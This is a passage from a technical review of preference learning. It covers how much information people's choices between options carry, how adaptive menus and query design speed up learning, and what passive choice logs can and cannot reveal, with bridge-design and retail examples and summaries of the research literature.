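| 8 | 3 | 1.72 | 2 | 12 |

When an engineer chooses wrongly between two options 20% of the time, each pick loses almost three quarters of its information. The engineer is right as often as someone who pays attention 60% of the time and tosses a coin otherwise, because half of the coin tosses come out right. If the solver knew which picks were coin tosses, it could ignore them and would get 0.6 bits per pick on average. Because it doesn't know, it loses another 0.32 bits, which leaves 0.28.

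Larger menus look much better in the table partly because the error rate is held constant. Picking the best of eight designs 80% of the time is much harder than picking the better of two that often. Pallone and colleagues warn that mistakes probably become more common as menus grow, and that with too many options the picks may stop containing useful information. By the same formula, though, a menu of four carries more information than a pair with a 20% error rate as long as its own error rate stays below about 46%.

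Counting bits can overstate the benefit of larger menus. Pallone and colleagues simulated readers choosing among 13,108 physics papers, then measured how often the system mispredicted a reader's choice from a new random pair. Menus of three did better than pairs only when readers rarely made mistakes and the system started with little information about them. When readers often made mistakes, the system learned nothing useful from menus of three. Pallone and colleagues concluded that pairs are more robust.

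The counts in the table are also minimums. If the bridge solver uses its 11 two-way picks to ask one of the three questions five times and the others three times each, then takes the majority answer to each, it gets all three right only 76% of the time. If it instead repeats each question until one answer leads by four, it finds the engineer's goal 98.8% of the time, but needs about 20 picks on average.

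In longer searches, a smaller share of the comparisons goes towards making the result reliable. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) gives a formula for the number of comparisons needed to find a position in an ordered list when each comparison has a fixed probability of being wrong. The search for an ideal span is one such problem. For a million positions, 20% errors and a 1% chance of ending in the wrong place, the main terms of the formula come to about 82 comparisons. About 71 of these provide the bits needed to identify the position, and the other 11 provide the required reliability.

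A solver that stops early runs a high risk of being wrong. Fano's inequality, a standard result that Pallone and colleagues also use, gives the minimum risk. If there are N equally likely goals and the solver has gained I bits on average, its best guess is wrong with a probability of at least 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ N. After 36 pairs with 20% errors, the solver has at most 10 bits, so if it started with a million goals, it still guesses wrong at least 45% of the time. The minimum is this low because 10 bits is an average, and the solver could learn everything about half of the engineers it meets and nothing about the other half.

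### Accepting, rejecting and what control adds

Many solvers show one design at a time, and the engineer accepts it or sends it back. With two possible answers, each answer carries at most 1 bit. But if the engineer accepts 95% of the designs, the solver can nearly always predict the answer, and the answer's entropy is only 0.05 × log₂ 20 + 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) = 0.29 bits. An answer can reveal at most that much about the goal, and it reveals nothing if the rejections are accidents. Finding one goal in a million would take at least 70 such answers, compared with 20 if acceptance and rejection were equally likely.

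Approvals carry no information when people approve everything. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) describes a case where every sample gets a positive label, so the labels add nothing to the samples themselves. If the learner instead sees preferences between pairs of the same samples, its error in estimating the unknown quantity can shrink quickly, in proportion to 1/n for n samples. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out that a thumbs-up can also mean different things to different evaluators. A comparison avoids this ambiguity, though its usefulness depends heavily on which items the experimenter pairs.

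To get a full bit from each answer, the solver would have to show bridge designs that it expects the engineer to reject half the time. This conflicts with a solver's ordinary job of proposing designs people accept. A solver that already does this job well learns little from each acceptance.

Control over menus therefore doesn't raise the limit, but it lets the solver get close to it. In a passive log where the solver was always 95% sure which design in the pair was better, each pick provides 0.06 bits at a 20% error rate. Reaching the 3 bits in the bridge example would then take at least 54 picks, while evenly split pairs could do it in as few as 11.

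Control over the options can also reduce the number of mistakes, if people make more mistakes when the options are close. Pallone and colleagues assume that closeness has no effect on the error rate. It does in the logit choice model, which better fits the repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. People who first called one answer much better preferred it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for those who first called it slightly better. If all the disagreement came from independent errors, these figures would correspond to error rates of about 15% and 29%, or 0.38 and 0.13 bits per pick. The figures come from only 46 and 29 comparisons. Still, a solver that can exaggerate the difference between two designs should get more information from each pair, though never more than 1 bit.

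### Information from outside the picks

These limits apply to a solver that sees only which option the chooser picked. Most real systems record more, such as how long the person took to choose. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a model from psychology in which evidence for one option or the other builds up, with random noise, until it reaches a threshold. The bigger the gap in utility between the options, the faster this happens.

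In the units of their model, the chooser picks the better option 99.75% of the time when the gap is 3, and 99.999% of the time when it is 6. Someone who saw only the picks would need hundreds of them to tell these gaps apart, because even at a gap of 3 the chooser errs only about once in 400. But the average decision takes half as long at the larger gap. Sawarni and colleagues show that when utility is a weighted sum of features, the error of an estimate based on picks alone grows exponentially with the size of the utilities, and that adding response times reduces this to polynomial growth.

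*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives a related result for models that adapt to a new person from a few examples. Two-way picks alone are not always enough for this, because they show only which option the person prefers, but adding response times makes them enough. In practice, response time also depends on how long the options take to read, so it is a noisier clue for bridge designs than for pictures.

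Comments and edits can carry far more information than a pick. If the engineer sends back one remark out of a thousand that seemed equally likely, the remark carries about 10 bits, as much as ten error-free picks from pairs. An engineer who drags a pier to a new position has picked from hundreds of options. The system can also learn from the wording of the task. If the engineer's brief requests a bridge that stays open during floods, it reveals the preference for clearance that the solver in the earlier example missed, and does so before the first menu is shown.

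Several choosers with the same goal provide more information than one. *On Decentralized Estimation with Active Queries* (2013) describes a proof that the most a group can provide is the sum of its members' channel capacities. A thousand engineers who share a goal and each judge one pair with a 20% error rate could provide at most 278 bits about it. On average, questioning them one at a time yields no more information than questioning them all at once with the best joint plan. If their goals differ, one engineer's choices reveal less about another's goal, but they still show the solver which goals are common.

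The solver may therefore start with far less uncertainty than the number of possible goals suggests. *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016) explains that if the answers are error-free and the solver can ask any yes-or-no question, the best strategy needs fewer than H + 1 questions on average, where H is the starting entropy in bits. Suppose there are a million possible goals, but 99% of engineers are split equally among eight common ones, and the rest are spread evenly over the others. The entropy is then 3.25 bits, compared with 19.9 if all the goals were equally likely, so the solver needs fewer than 4.3 questions on average.

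Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues (2024), in *On Bits and Bandits*, connect such figures to performance. They study an agent that repeatedly chooses from K options with unknown average rewards, and they measure its regret, the reward it misses by not always taking the best option. If the agent gathers at most R bits about which option is best, its worst-case regret over T rounds is at least proportional to √(TK log K / R), so quadrupling R halves this minimum. For two standard methods, they also cite an upper limit on regret proportional to √(KTH), where H is the agent's initial uncertainty about the best option. Starting with 5 bits of uncertainty instead of 20 halves that limit.

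A chatbot can build up this kind of prior information from old conversations. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts to infer their preferences on ten topics, such as entertainment and communication, from past sessions. These memories did not reliably improve the chatbot's answers. When it had ordinary instructions to use them where relevant, people preferred its answer 38.7% of the time and the answer written without memories 41.9% of the time.

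## Theory: choosing informative menus, and how much faster they learn

A solver that controls its menus needs a rule for choosing the next one. The usual rule comes from a statistics paper, Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), which proposed judging an experiment by how much information it is expected to provide, given what the experimenter already believes. Lindley applied the measure to designing experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision.

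### Scoring a menu before showing it

For menus, the rule works like this:

1. Give every possible goal a probability.
2. For each menu the solver could show, work out how likely each pick is under each goal.
3. Calculate the menu's expected information gain, which is the entropy of the pick minus its average entropy given the goal.
4. Show the menu with the highest score.
5. After the pick, multiply each goal's probability by the chance of that pick under that goal, rescale the results so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2.

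Suppose the solver has narrowed the engineer's goal to two equally likely possibilities, low building cost and low upkeep, and can show one of three pairs of designs. The designs in the first pair differ only in the colour of their railings, so the engineer picks each half the time under either goal. In the second pair, one design is cheap to build and the other is cheap to maintain. An engineer who cares about building cost picks the cheap-to-build design 90% of the time, and one who cares about upkeep picks it 10% of the time. The designs in the third pair differ only in building cost, so an engineer who cares about upkeep is indifferent between them.

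| Pair | Picks first design if building cost matters | Picks first design if upkeep matters | Entropy of the pick | Average entropy given the goal | Expected information gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Railings | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Building cost against upkeep | 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Building cost only | 90% | 50% | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

The picks from the first two pairs are equally hard to predict, but the solver can't learn anything about the goal from the choice of railings in the first pair, because knowing the goal wouldn't help it predict that choice.

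The solver therefore shows the second pair. If the engineer picks the design that is cheap to build, the probability that building cost matters rises from 50% to 90%. Another pair of the same kind now has an expected gain of only 0.21 bits. If the engineer makes the same choice again, the probability rises to 98.8%. The opposite choice would return it to 50%.

### Menus for measuring weights

Listing every possible goal works when there are two or eight of them, but not when the goal is a list of weights for d features, as in Pallone and colleagues' model, because each weight could be any number. Statisticians use Fisher information to describe how precisely they can estimate such weights from a pick. It is high when a small change in the weights would noticeably change the chance of each pick.

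For a pair of designs under the logit choice model, let x be the list of differences between their features, and let p be the chance that the person picks the first one. The Fisher information from one pick is

p(1 − p) × x xᵀ

Here x xᵀ is a matrix, a square table of numbers whose entry in row i and column j is the difference in feature i times the difference in feature j. With only one feature, the formula becomes p(1 − p)x², and after n picks the standard error of the estimated weight is about 1/√(n × information).

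The table below applies this to two engineers who care only about cost. The first gives it a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.5.

| Difference in cost | First engineer picks the cheaper design | Information | Second engineer picks the cheaper design | Information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.002 | 51% | 0.002 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 62% | 0.24 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 77% | 1.02 |
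| 4.8 | 99% | 0.19 | 92% | 1.76 |

The solver learns almost nothing about how much cost matters if the costs are almost equal, and little if they differ so much that the engineer nearly always takes the cheaper design. For the first engineer, the best difference is 2.4, which lets the solver estimate the weight from 100 picks with a standard error of about 0.15. At a difference of 0.1, the standard error would be about 2, which is too large to be useful when the weight is 1.

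The best difference for the second engineer is 4.8. If the solver shows the first engineer a pair with that difference, it gets less than half the information that the best pair for that engineer would give. So the best menu depends on the weights, which the solver doesn't know yet. Fixing the menus in advance means either guessing the weights or accepting menus that work acceptably over a wide range of them. An adaptive solver can start with a poor guess and improve its menus as it sees more picks.

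With several features, the solver also has to vary them separately. Suppose one bridge is better than the other by one unit in cost and by one unit in piers, so that x = (1, 1). The solver learns only about the sum of the two weights from this pair, no matter how often it shows it. It can tell the weights apart if it also shows pairs where the cheaper bridge is worse on piers.

The solver can add the matrices from different picks, but to compare two sets of menus it needs a single number for each. D-optimality uses the determinant of the summed matrix, which is zero if the solver shows only the (1, 1) pair. Increasing the determinant shrinks the volume of the region of weights that fit the picks reasonably well. Once the solver has a fairly good estimate of the weights, the menu with the highest expected information gain is roughly the one that increases the determinant most. G-optimality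 instead minimises the largest prediction variance over all the pairs whose outcome the solver may have to predict.

These criteria can recommend different menus. Suppose the solver has 100 picks to divide between two pairs of designs. The designs in each pair differ by one unit of a single feature, and each pair tests a different feature. The engineer picks the first design 50% of the time in one pair and 90% in the other. D-optimality gives each pair 50 picks. G-optimality gives about 74 to the 90% pair, because each pick from that pair carries less information and the solver therefore needs more picks to reach the same precision.

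### Close calls

That last recommendation is odd if the solver only needs to know which design the engineer prefers, since the answer for the lopsided pair soon becomes clear. Zhao and Jun (2026) make this criticism of both criteria in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. They study the training of reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people should like them. They want to predict the preferred answer in every pair, so only the sign of the utility gap matters. An estimated gap of 3, give or take 2, already makes the sign clear, while an estimate of 0.2, give or take 1, leaves it in doubt despite the smaller margin of error.

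Zhao and Jun propose a simple rule that scores each pair by its margin of error minus the size of its estimated gap. The first pair scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the second scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the solver shows the second.

They prove how much the near-tie rule can reduce the number of picks needed when there are d pairs, each depending on its own weight. One pair has a small gap, ε, and the rest have a gap of 1. G-optimality spreads the picks almost evenly across the pairs and needs on the order of d/ε² of them. The near-tie rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε², because it soon stops showing the easy pairs. With 100 pairs and a small gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 picks for G-optimality and 200 for the near-tie rule, ignoring constants and logarithms.

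Zhao and Jun also give a more elaborate method with a guarantee for any set of pairs. It works in rounds and stops targeting a pair once it has determined that pair's sign. As long as no pick is too predictable, the main term in the number of picks is within a constant factor of the fewest that any method could need. The guarantee requires extra picks, because the formula for the margins of error is valid only if the menus don't depend on the picks. At the end, the method shows all the menus from its main rounds again and estimates the weights from the new picks alone.

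They tested the simple near-tie rule on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which people had already chosen between pairs of chatbot answers. Each method selected pairs in batches of 50, and the recorded choices were used to train a reward model. Over 50 runs, the reward models trained with the near-tie rule predicted other choices in the dataset better than those trained with random selection or four other methods. D-optimality did well early on but then improved slowly. Selecting the pairs with the smallest estimated gap, regardless of the margin of error, started slowly but nearly caught up. They then used the reward models to pick the best of eight chatbot answers, and evaluated the picks with two larger reward models. The near-tie rule again did best, but its lead over D-optimality was smaller, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

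Choosing pairs only by their estimated gap can fail badly. Zhao and Jun ran a simulation with 100 pairs and 15 features, including 40 close calls that varied along the same two directions in the space of features. The method that showed the pairs with the smallest estimated gaps concentrated on these close calls, learned little about the other directions, and settled far fewer pairs than random selection did. A practical version of Zhao and Jun's elaborate method settled the most.

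The advice to show near-ties is consistent with the railings example, where a perfect tie carried no information, because a pair can look like a tie for two reasons. The possible goals may disagree strongly about it and cancel out, as they do for building cost against upkeep, or they may all imply that the engineer doesn't care. The margin of error is wide in the first case and narrow in the second, so the near-tie rule gives the railings a low score.

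Methods differ in how they treat pairs of designs with a tiny utility gap. With a gap of 0.1, the engineer picks the better design only 52.5% of the time. If the solver doesn't know which design is better, a pick provides 0.0018 bits about that, so finding out takes more than 500 picks. Zhao and Jun's method uses that many picks because it aims to get every pair right. A solver that maximises expected information gain shows other menus for as long as they provide more information. The second policy seems better for choosing a bridge, since an engineer loses almost nothing by getting the slightly worse of two nearly equal designs.

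### Constructing the options

Scoring every pair can take a lot of computation, since a million designs make about 500 billion pairs. A solver that generates its own designs can instead work out what the ideal pair would look like and construct it. Researchers call this query synthesis.

*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) derives the best pair of options to show someone who has an ideal point in the space of features and prefers options closer to it. The system represents its beliefs about the ideal point as a bell-shaped distribution around its best estimate. The two options should lie at equal distances on opposite sides of that estimate, so that the person is equally likely to pick either one. They should differ in the direction where the system is most uncertain.

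Suppose the solver estimates that the engineer wants a 60-metre span and a 10-metre-wide deck, but its estimate of the span is much less certain. It might offer spans of 45 and 75 metres, both with a 10-metre-wide deck, even though it estimates that the engineer would prefer a 60-metre span to either.

How far apart the options should be depends on how people make mistakes. Nadagouda and colleagues assume that answers are unreliable when two options are nearly identical or so different that people have no common ground for comparing them. The best distance is then somewhere in between. In many other models, people always find it easier to compare options that are further apart, which favours extreme pairs.

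In simulations, constructing the options gave better estimates of a person's ideal point than picking the best pair from a fixed pool. It also beat an earlier way of constructing pairs when answers were noisy, although the authors note that the earlier method wasn't designed for their model of mistakes. They then used their method to tune the controller of a simulated robot. It gave the best results in every test, though selecting from a pool sometimes came close.

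### How much faster adaptive menus can be

The speed-up is easiest to see when the solver is looking for a single number. Suppose the engineer always answers correctly and will accept any sound bridge that costs less than some limit between 0 and 100 million dollars. If the solver halves the range with each offer, as in the earlier search for an ideal span, seven answers narrow it to less than 1 million dollars.

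In a passive log, the solver has to work with whatever costs came up. If the costs are random, the highest accepted cost and the lowest rejected one are about 2 million apart on average after 100 answers. So finding the limit to within 1% takes on the order of 100 random answers instead of seven halvings. The difference grows quickly with the precision required. Finding the limit to within 10% takes about four halvings or ten random answers, while finding it to within one part in a million takes 20 halvings or about a million random answers.

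Much of this advantage remains if the engineer sometimes makes mistakes, as long as the mistakes are equally common at every cost. Castro and Nowak's *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* describes a form of bisection that allows for such mistakes. The solver gives every possible limit a probability and offers a bridge at the median, so that the true limit is equally likely to be above or below it. If the engineer errs 20% of the time, the first answer puts 80% of the probability on the side it indicates, and the solver moves to the new median. This is the five-step rule from the start of the section, applied to a threshold. For a closely related method, the error falls exponentially with the number of answers, while with n passive records it falls in proportion to 1/n.

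*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) considers a person who ranks n objects by their distance from an ideal point in a space of d features. The learner knows the objects' positions in this space and has to find the ranking from the person's error-free picks between pairs. Without the features, a thousand objects could be in any of 1000! orders, and finding the right one would take at least 8,530 picks. With five features, only about 10²⁶ orders are possible, so the minimum falls to about 88 picks.

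Their method takes the objects in random order and adds them to the ranking one at a time. Previous picks usually imply how a new object compares with an earlier one, and the method makes the comparison only when they don't. Each pair of objects has a boundary halfway between them, and a pick shows which side of it the ideal point is on. Once the method has ranked k objects, the region that could contain the ideal point is small, and the chance that a new boundary crosses it is proportional to 1/k². A new object adds k boundaries, so it needs a number of comparisons proportional to k × 1/k² = 1/k. Summing over all n objects gives a total proportional to log n.

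On average, the method needs on the order of d log n comparisons for n objects with d features. For a thousand objects with five features, that is on the order of a hundred of the 499,500 possible pairs. In Jamieson and Nowak's simulations with 100 objects and up to 100 features, the method never used more than twice the theoretical minimum.

Random pairs do far worse. The ideal point lies in a small region with at least d boundaries, and to be sure of the ranking the learner needs the pick for each one. The chance that a random sample of m of the N possible pairs includes d particular pairs is about (m/N)^d. For five features, the learner needs about 435,000 random pairs for an even chance of finding the ranking. Planning the pairs in advance doesn't solve this, because the planner doesn't know which region the ideal point is in. Jamieson and Nowak conclude that any selection made before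 the picks come in requires almost all of the pairs.

The contrast is so large because the learner must get the whole ranking exactly right, including the order of objects that are almost tied. With random, error-free examples, a learner's error rate typically falls to about the number of unknowns divided by the number of examples. By this rule of thumb, about a thousand random pairs should be enough to predict 99% of the others. An adaptive learner would still reach that accuracy faster, but by a factor of tens rather than thousands.

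The d log n figure is also an average over the possible rankings. Even with two features, the objects can be arranged so that some rankings take at least n − 1 comparisons.

The reduction in comparisons was smaller with human data. Jamieson and Nowak placed 100 audio signals on a two-dimensional map using people's judgements of how similar the signals were. An error-tolerant version of their method needed 14.5% of the comparisons. It ordered 31% of the pairs differently from the human judgements, compared with 23% for the map itself, which they had fitted to all the judgements.

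### When the gain shrinks

People probably make more mistakes when an offer is close to their limit, and an adaptive learner makes mostly such offers. Castro and Nowak calculate the effect on excess error, which is how much more often the learner's predictions are wrong than those of someone who knows the true limit. If the chance of acceptance passes smoothly through 50% at the limit, as in the logit choice model, excess error after n answers falls at best in proportion to 1/n for adaptive learning and n^(−2/3) for passive learning. Ignoring constants, reaching an excess error of 1% takes about 100 answers with adaptive learning and 1,000 with passive learning.

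So the exponential advantage is gone, although a tenfold reduction in answers is still useful. Even that reduction disappears if the chance of acceptance is almost flat around the limit, because the answers then barely indicate which way the solver should move. With several features, passive and adaptive learning both need more answers, but Castro and Nowak's formulas imply the same ratio between them.

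Later results are somewhat more encouraging. In *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, Hanneke and Yang (2015) prove that under a standard model of noise near the boundary, adaptive learning always needs fewer labels than passive learning once the required accuracy is high enough. In *Interactive Machine Learning*, Zhu (2023) restores the exponential reduction in labels without assuming low noise, by letting the learner abstain from uncertain predictions for a controlled penalty. In the bridge example, the solver could leave the nearly equal designs unranked instead of using 500 picks on them.

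Adaptation also helps less when the options share no features. In Jamieson and Nowak's setting, a pick between two bridges gives information about all the others because it narrows down the ideal point. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016) study items without known features in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*. The learner knows only which item won each comparison. An item's score is its chance of beating another item chosen at random. Their method compares each item with randomly chosen others and stops once its place in the ranking is clear.

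If the scores are evenly spaced, finding the top items takes on the order of n² comparisons with this method and n³ with a passive one. For a thousand items, that means a million comparisons instead of a billion, though even a million is impractical. Adaptation gains almost nothing if all the top items have one score and all the others have another, because then no item is easier to place than the rest. Heckel and colleagues prove that assuming the logit choice model reduces the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor, provided that no comparison is close to certain.

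Accepting some mistakes saves more comparisons. Heckel, Simchowitz and colleagues (2018), in *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, show that when scores are evenly spaced, allowing h wrong items on the list reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of about h. Finding the best 100 of 1,000 items with up to ten mistakes would take on the order of 100,000 comparisons, which would still require many people.

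All these methods can go wrong if their assumptions are false. In one experiment in the 2016 paper, Heckel and colleagues started with ten items that followed the logit choice model and replaced some of the win probabilities with random numbers. Two methods that relied on a model of the choices then needed many more comparisons and often named the wrong winner, while the method that only counted wins remained reliable.

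Adaptive menus add a risk, because an early mistake affects which menus come next. Suppose a solver looks for the engineer's cost limit by simple halving and assumes every answer is correct, but the engineer errs 20% of the time. All seven answers are correct only 21% of the time. After a wrong answer, the solver searches a range that doesn't contain the limit and never offers anything outside it. A passive log has answers from the whole range, so mistakes show up as contradictions, such as a rejected bridge that costs less than several accepted ones. Castro and Nowak report that many practical active learners do very well with a few labels but get worse as the number grows, often falling behind passive methods. They suspect that the first few labels sidetrack these learners. Showing some menus at random would help a solver notice such errors, but would slow it down.

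Finally, the solver may not have the options it needs. If the only bridges available cost 20, 40, 60 and 80 million dollars, an adaptive solver needs two or three answers to find which of these costs the limit falls between, and a log needs four, one for each bridge. Further answers about these bridges can't narrow the limit any more. Nadagouda and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced each ideal pair with a pair of nearby items from a pool. With 500 items, this worked as well as searching the whole pool for the best pair, but with 100 items it stopped improving after a while. Even a solver that can design any bridge may have this problem if it is only allowed to show good ones, because the pairs that would separate the remaining goals may include designs nobody would want to build.

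## What passive records reveal

Most logs of people's choices are passive, since they come from firms doing other work, such as building bridges or selling drinks. How much we can learn from such a log depends mainly on how its menus varied. At one extreme, everyone saw the same menu, and at the other, someone designed each menu as an experiment. Real logs usually fall in between, because menus change for other reasons.

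### What a log can leave out

Suppose a firm offers 100 engineers a choice of an arch, a beam bridge and a cable-stayed bridge, and 30 pick the arch, 40 the beam bridge and 30 the cable-stayed bridge. Another 100 engineers are offered only the beam bridge, because the steel for the other two has run out. If the firm now drops only the arch, the number of the next 100 engineers who take the cable-stayed bridge could be 60, if everyone who likes the arch best likes the cable-stayed bridge second best, or 30, if they would all rather have the beam bridge. The firm's records fit both answers because it has always offered the arch and the cable-stayed bridge together or not at all. The logit choice model would predict 43, but only because it assumes that the arch's share splits between the other two bridges in proportion to their own shares.

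*Experimental Assortments for Choice Estimation and Nest Identification* (Yu, Ma and Zhao, 2026) gives a similar example with drinks. On a day without apple juice, sales of orange juice double while sales of milk and boba rise by only 20%, so the two juices are close substitutes. But milk and boba are always offered together or not at all, so the sales can't show whether they are close substitutes too.

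A log also lacks data on any menu that was never shown, even if every item on that menu was. Dong, Mo and colleagues (2025) give an example in *PASTA* that also applies to bridge designs. A firm earns $1 million when an engineer accepts design A and $5 million for design B. It has only offered them separately, and half of the engineers accepted each. Perhaps all engineers are lukewarm about both designs, and would pick A, B or neither equally often from a joint menu. The firm would then earn an average of $2 million from that menu, less than the $2.5 million it gets from B alone. Or perhaps half of them love A and dislike B, while the other half feel the opposite. About 91% would then accept one of the two, and the joint menu would earn $2.7 million. Even with an infinitely long log of separate offers, the firm couldn't determine whether the joint menu would earn more than B alone.

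The third problem arises when a system shows the options it already rates highest. Suppose 60% of engineers would accept a striking bridge, and a solver keeps proposing one only while acceptances at least equal rejections. There is a 40% chance that the first engineer rejects it, which would end the proposals. The probability that the solver eventually stops proposing the bridge is two thirds. Its log then has more rejections than acceptances for a design that most engineers would have liked, and it never collects the evidence that would correct this. If the solver instead overrates a design, it keeps showing that design until enough rejections accumulate to correct the error.

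### Menus that change by accident

When a vending machine runs out of a snack, the next customer has one fewer option. In *Demand Estimation Under Incomplete Product Availability* (working paper 2008, journal version 2013), Conlon and Mortimer used a year of data from 54 machines that reported their sales and stock every four hours. The operator affects how often products run out by deciding how much to load, but doesn't choose which customers find them missing. If customers choose from what is there, each stock-out is a small natural experiment on what they buy instead.

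This works only if someone records the menus. An analyst who ignores stock-outs underestimates demand for the products that ran out and overestimates demand for whatever people bought instead. After correcting for this, Conlon and Mortimer estimated that stock-outs hurt profits by 8 to 12% more than the uncorrected model implied. They also had to estimate whether purchases came before or after a stock-out, since the vending machines reported only every four hours.

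A month in which only the arch was unavailable would similarly have answered the question about the cable-stayed bridge. But accidents make some options unavailable more often than others. Popular products are more likely to run out, for example, so a log of stock-outs probably has more evidence about what people buy instead of them than about what people buy instead of other products.

Language models also vary menus because they normally generate text by random sampling. When a person requests two drafts and picks one, the record gains a choice between two randomly generated options. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that a learner can use such records to find the best response efficiently. The number of comparisons needed to reduce the expected loss from choosing a wrong response to ε is proportional to log(1/ε).

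Adaptive halving achieved this kind of rate in the search for a cost limit, where random records did much worse. The difference is that the cost limit could be anywhere on a scale, while Kang assumes that the best response beats every other one by at least a fixed margin. Kang also assumes that the true preferences are among those the learner considers. The rate doesn't measure how common the useful pairs are. If one draft in a thousand is for a striking bridge, only about one pair in 500 includes such a draft, and if the model never produces one, the log can't contain any.

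Random sampling also helps when a system shapes its own evidence. Kang and an earlier paper, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), both find that systems learn efficiently when they shift towards the responses they currently rate highest, even with no special effort to explore. This is because the usual training method penalises a model for moving far from its starting point. It multiplies each response's original probability by e^(ηR), where R is the response's rating and η is the strength of the shift, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With η = 1 and ratings between −1 and 1, no probability changes by more than a factor of 7.4. A response that the original model gave 1% of the time therefore appears at least 0.13% of the time, however badly the system rates it.

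Showing people a wider variety of menus can matter more than designing the menus deliberately. In simulations with ten items, the menus Yu and colleagues designed reduced prediction error by up to 5.5% compared with the same number of random menus. But with plenty of data, random menus sometimes did better when the same number of choices could be spread over more distinct menus.

### How much variety is enough

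Retail researchers have worked out what a log must contain if a firm only wants to find the menu that earns the most. Dong and colleagues use a pessimistic method. It keeps every choice model that fits the log reasonably well, scores each menu by the lowest revenue any of these models predicts, and offers the menu with the highest score. In the example with designs A and B, the firm would keep offering B alone, because it is sure of $2.5 million from B and might get $2 million or less from offering both.

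Dong and colleagues prove that, given enough data, this method finds the best menu as long as that menu sometimes appears in the log. They consider this condition realistic because experts often selected past menus to maximise revenue. So a firm that mostly showed the menus it thought best did little harm to the search for the best one, provided it was sometimes right.

Han, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning an Optimal Assortment Policy under Observational Data*, need less from the log, but they assume the logit choice model. Under that model, the other items on the menu don't change the odds of someone picking the arch rather than nothing. So a firm can learn about the arch from one menu and the beam from another, and calculate how a menu with both would sell. Each item on the best menu must have appeared often enough, but not necessarily with the others. If menus hold at most K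 items and the rarest item on the best menu appeared n times, the expected revenue loss is at most about K/√n. Han and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this worst-case bound by more than a logarithmic factor.

This approach depends on the logit assumption being right. From the two 50% acceptance rates, the logit model would predict that engineers shown A and B together choose each a third of the time. That prediction doesn't account for the possibility that engineers are split into two camps. *Robust Assortment Optimization from Observational Data* (2026) extends the approach to cases where the choice model may be somewhat wrong. In its simulations, the log never contained the best menu as a whole, and pessimistic methods consistently learned from fewer records than methods that used the estimates unadjusted.

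Data from more customers can't make up for showing too few menus. In *The Value of Experiments in Assortment Optimization*, Ahmadnejadsaein, Bennouna and El Housni (2026) calculate the most a firm could still lose after seeing unlimited choices from a few menus selected in advance. Their formula places zero and the products' revenues on a line, then divides them into consecutive groups, with two more groups than menus. The worst-case loss is the width of the widest group when the groups are chosen to make that width as small as possible.

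Suppose four bridges earn $1, $2, $3 and $4 million. With no data, the best way to group the values 0 to 4 is {0, 1, 2} and {3, 4}, so the firm could lose up to $2 million per customer on average. One well-chosen menu allows the groups {0, 1}, {2, 3} and {4}, which cuts the maximum loss to $1 million. A second menu doesn't help, since two of the five values must still share a group, but a third brings the loss to zero. In general, eliminating the loss for n products requires n − 1 distinct menus, so a passive log with fewer menus can't do it, however long the log is.

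Finding the most profitable menu is easier than learning what people want. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study what can be learned about people's preferences from their choices between pairs. They prove that if the Bradley-Terry model describes the choices correctly, fitting it to enough data recovers people's preferences for the pairs in the log. If it doesn't, fitting it gives the closest approximation, with more weight on the pairs that appear most often. Two logs of the same people can then lead to different scores just because one system showed some pairs more often.

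The fitted model can also predict choices between pairs that never appeared in the log, if the log has enough of what Pukdee and colleagues call connectivity. Suppose a log compares arches only with arches and beams only with beams. Adding 5 to the utility of every arch wouldn't change the predictions for any of these comparisons, so we can't tell from the log whether people prefer arches or beams. A few comparisons between arches and beams would connect them, but only weakly. In simulations with 16 items, connectivity and accuracy both fell when the rejected options were nearly all very good or nearly all very bad.

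They also trained separate reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on general instructions to a chatbot. The models trained on two safety-focused datasets chose the better answer about 74% and 75% of the time. A third dataset had smaller utility gaps but better connectivity to the test questions, and its models scored 78%. The dataset that also supplied the test questions had large gaps and fairly good connectivity, and it gave the best result, 82%. These results suggest that connectivity matters as well as the size of the utility gaps, but they come from only four datasets.

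### Users who are still finding out

So far, the people choosing have known what they like. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) considers someone who learns what they like by trying things, such as a person new to a video app. This user accepts a recommendation unless another option already seems clearly better. The system sees only whether the user accepts, not how much they enjoyed the result.

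An acceptance may mean only that the user hasn't ruled the option out yet. A rejection is more informative, because it means the user now considers something else clearly better. But early rejections can be wrong, since the user may have had bad luck with a good option, so the system has to wait until the user has enough experience for rejections to be reliable.

To find the best option with an error probability of at most δ, the system needs on the order of 1/δ recommendations, compared with log(1/δ) if it could see how much the user enjoyed each one. Ignoring constants, reducing the risk of error from 1% to 0.1% takes ten times as many recommendations without that information and 1.5 times as many with it. Yao and colleagues prove that the 1/δ rate is the best possible even though their system chooses every recommendation, because choosing what to show can't reveal information that the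 user doesn't have yet.

### Records from coding assistants

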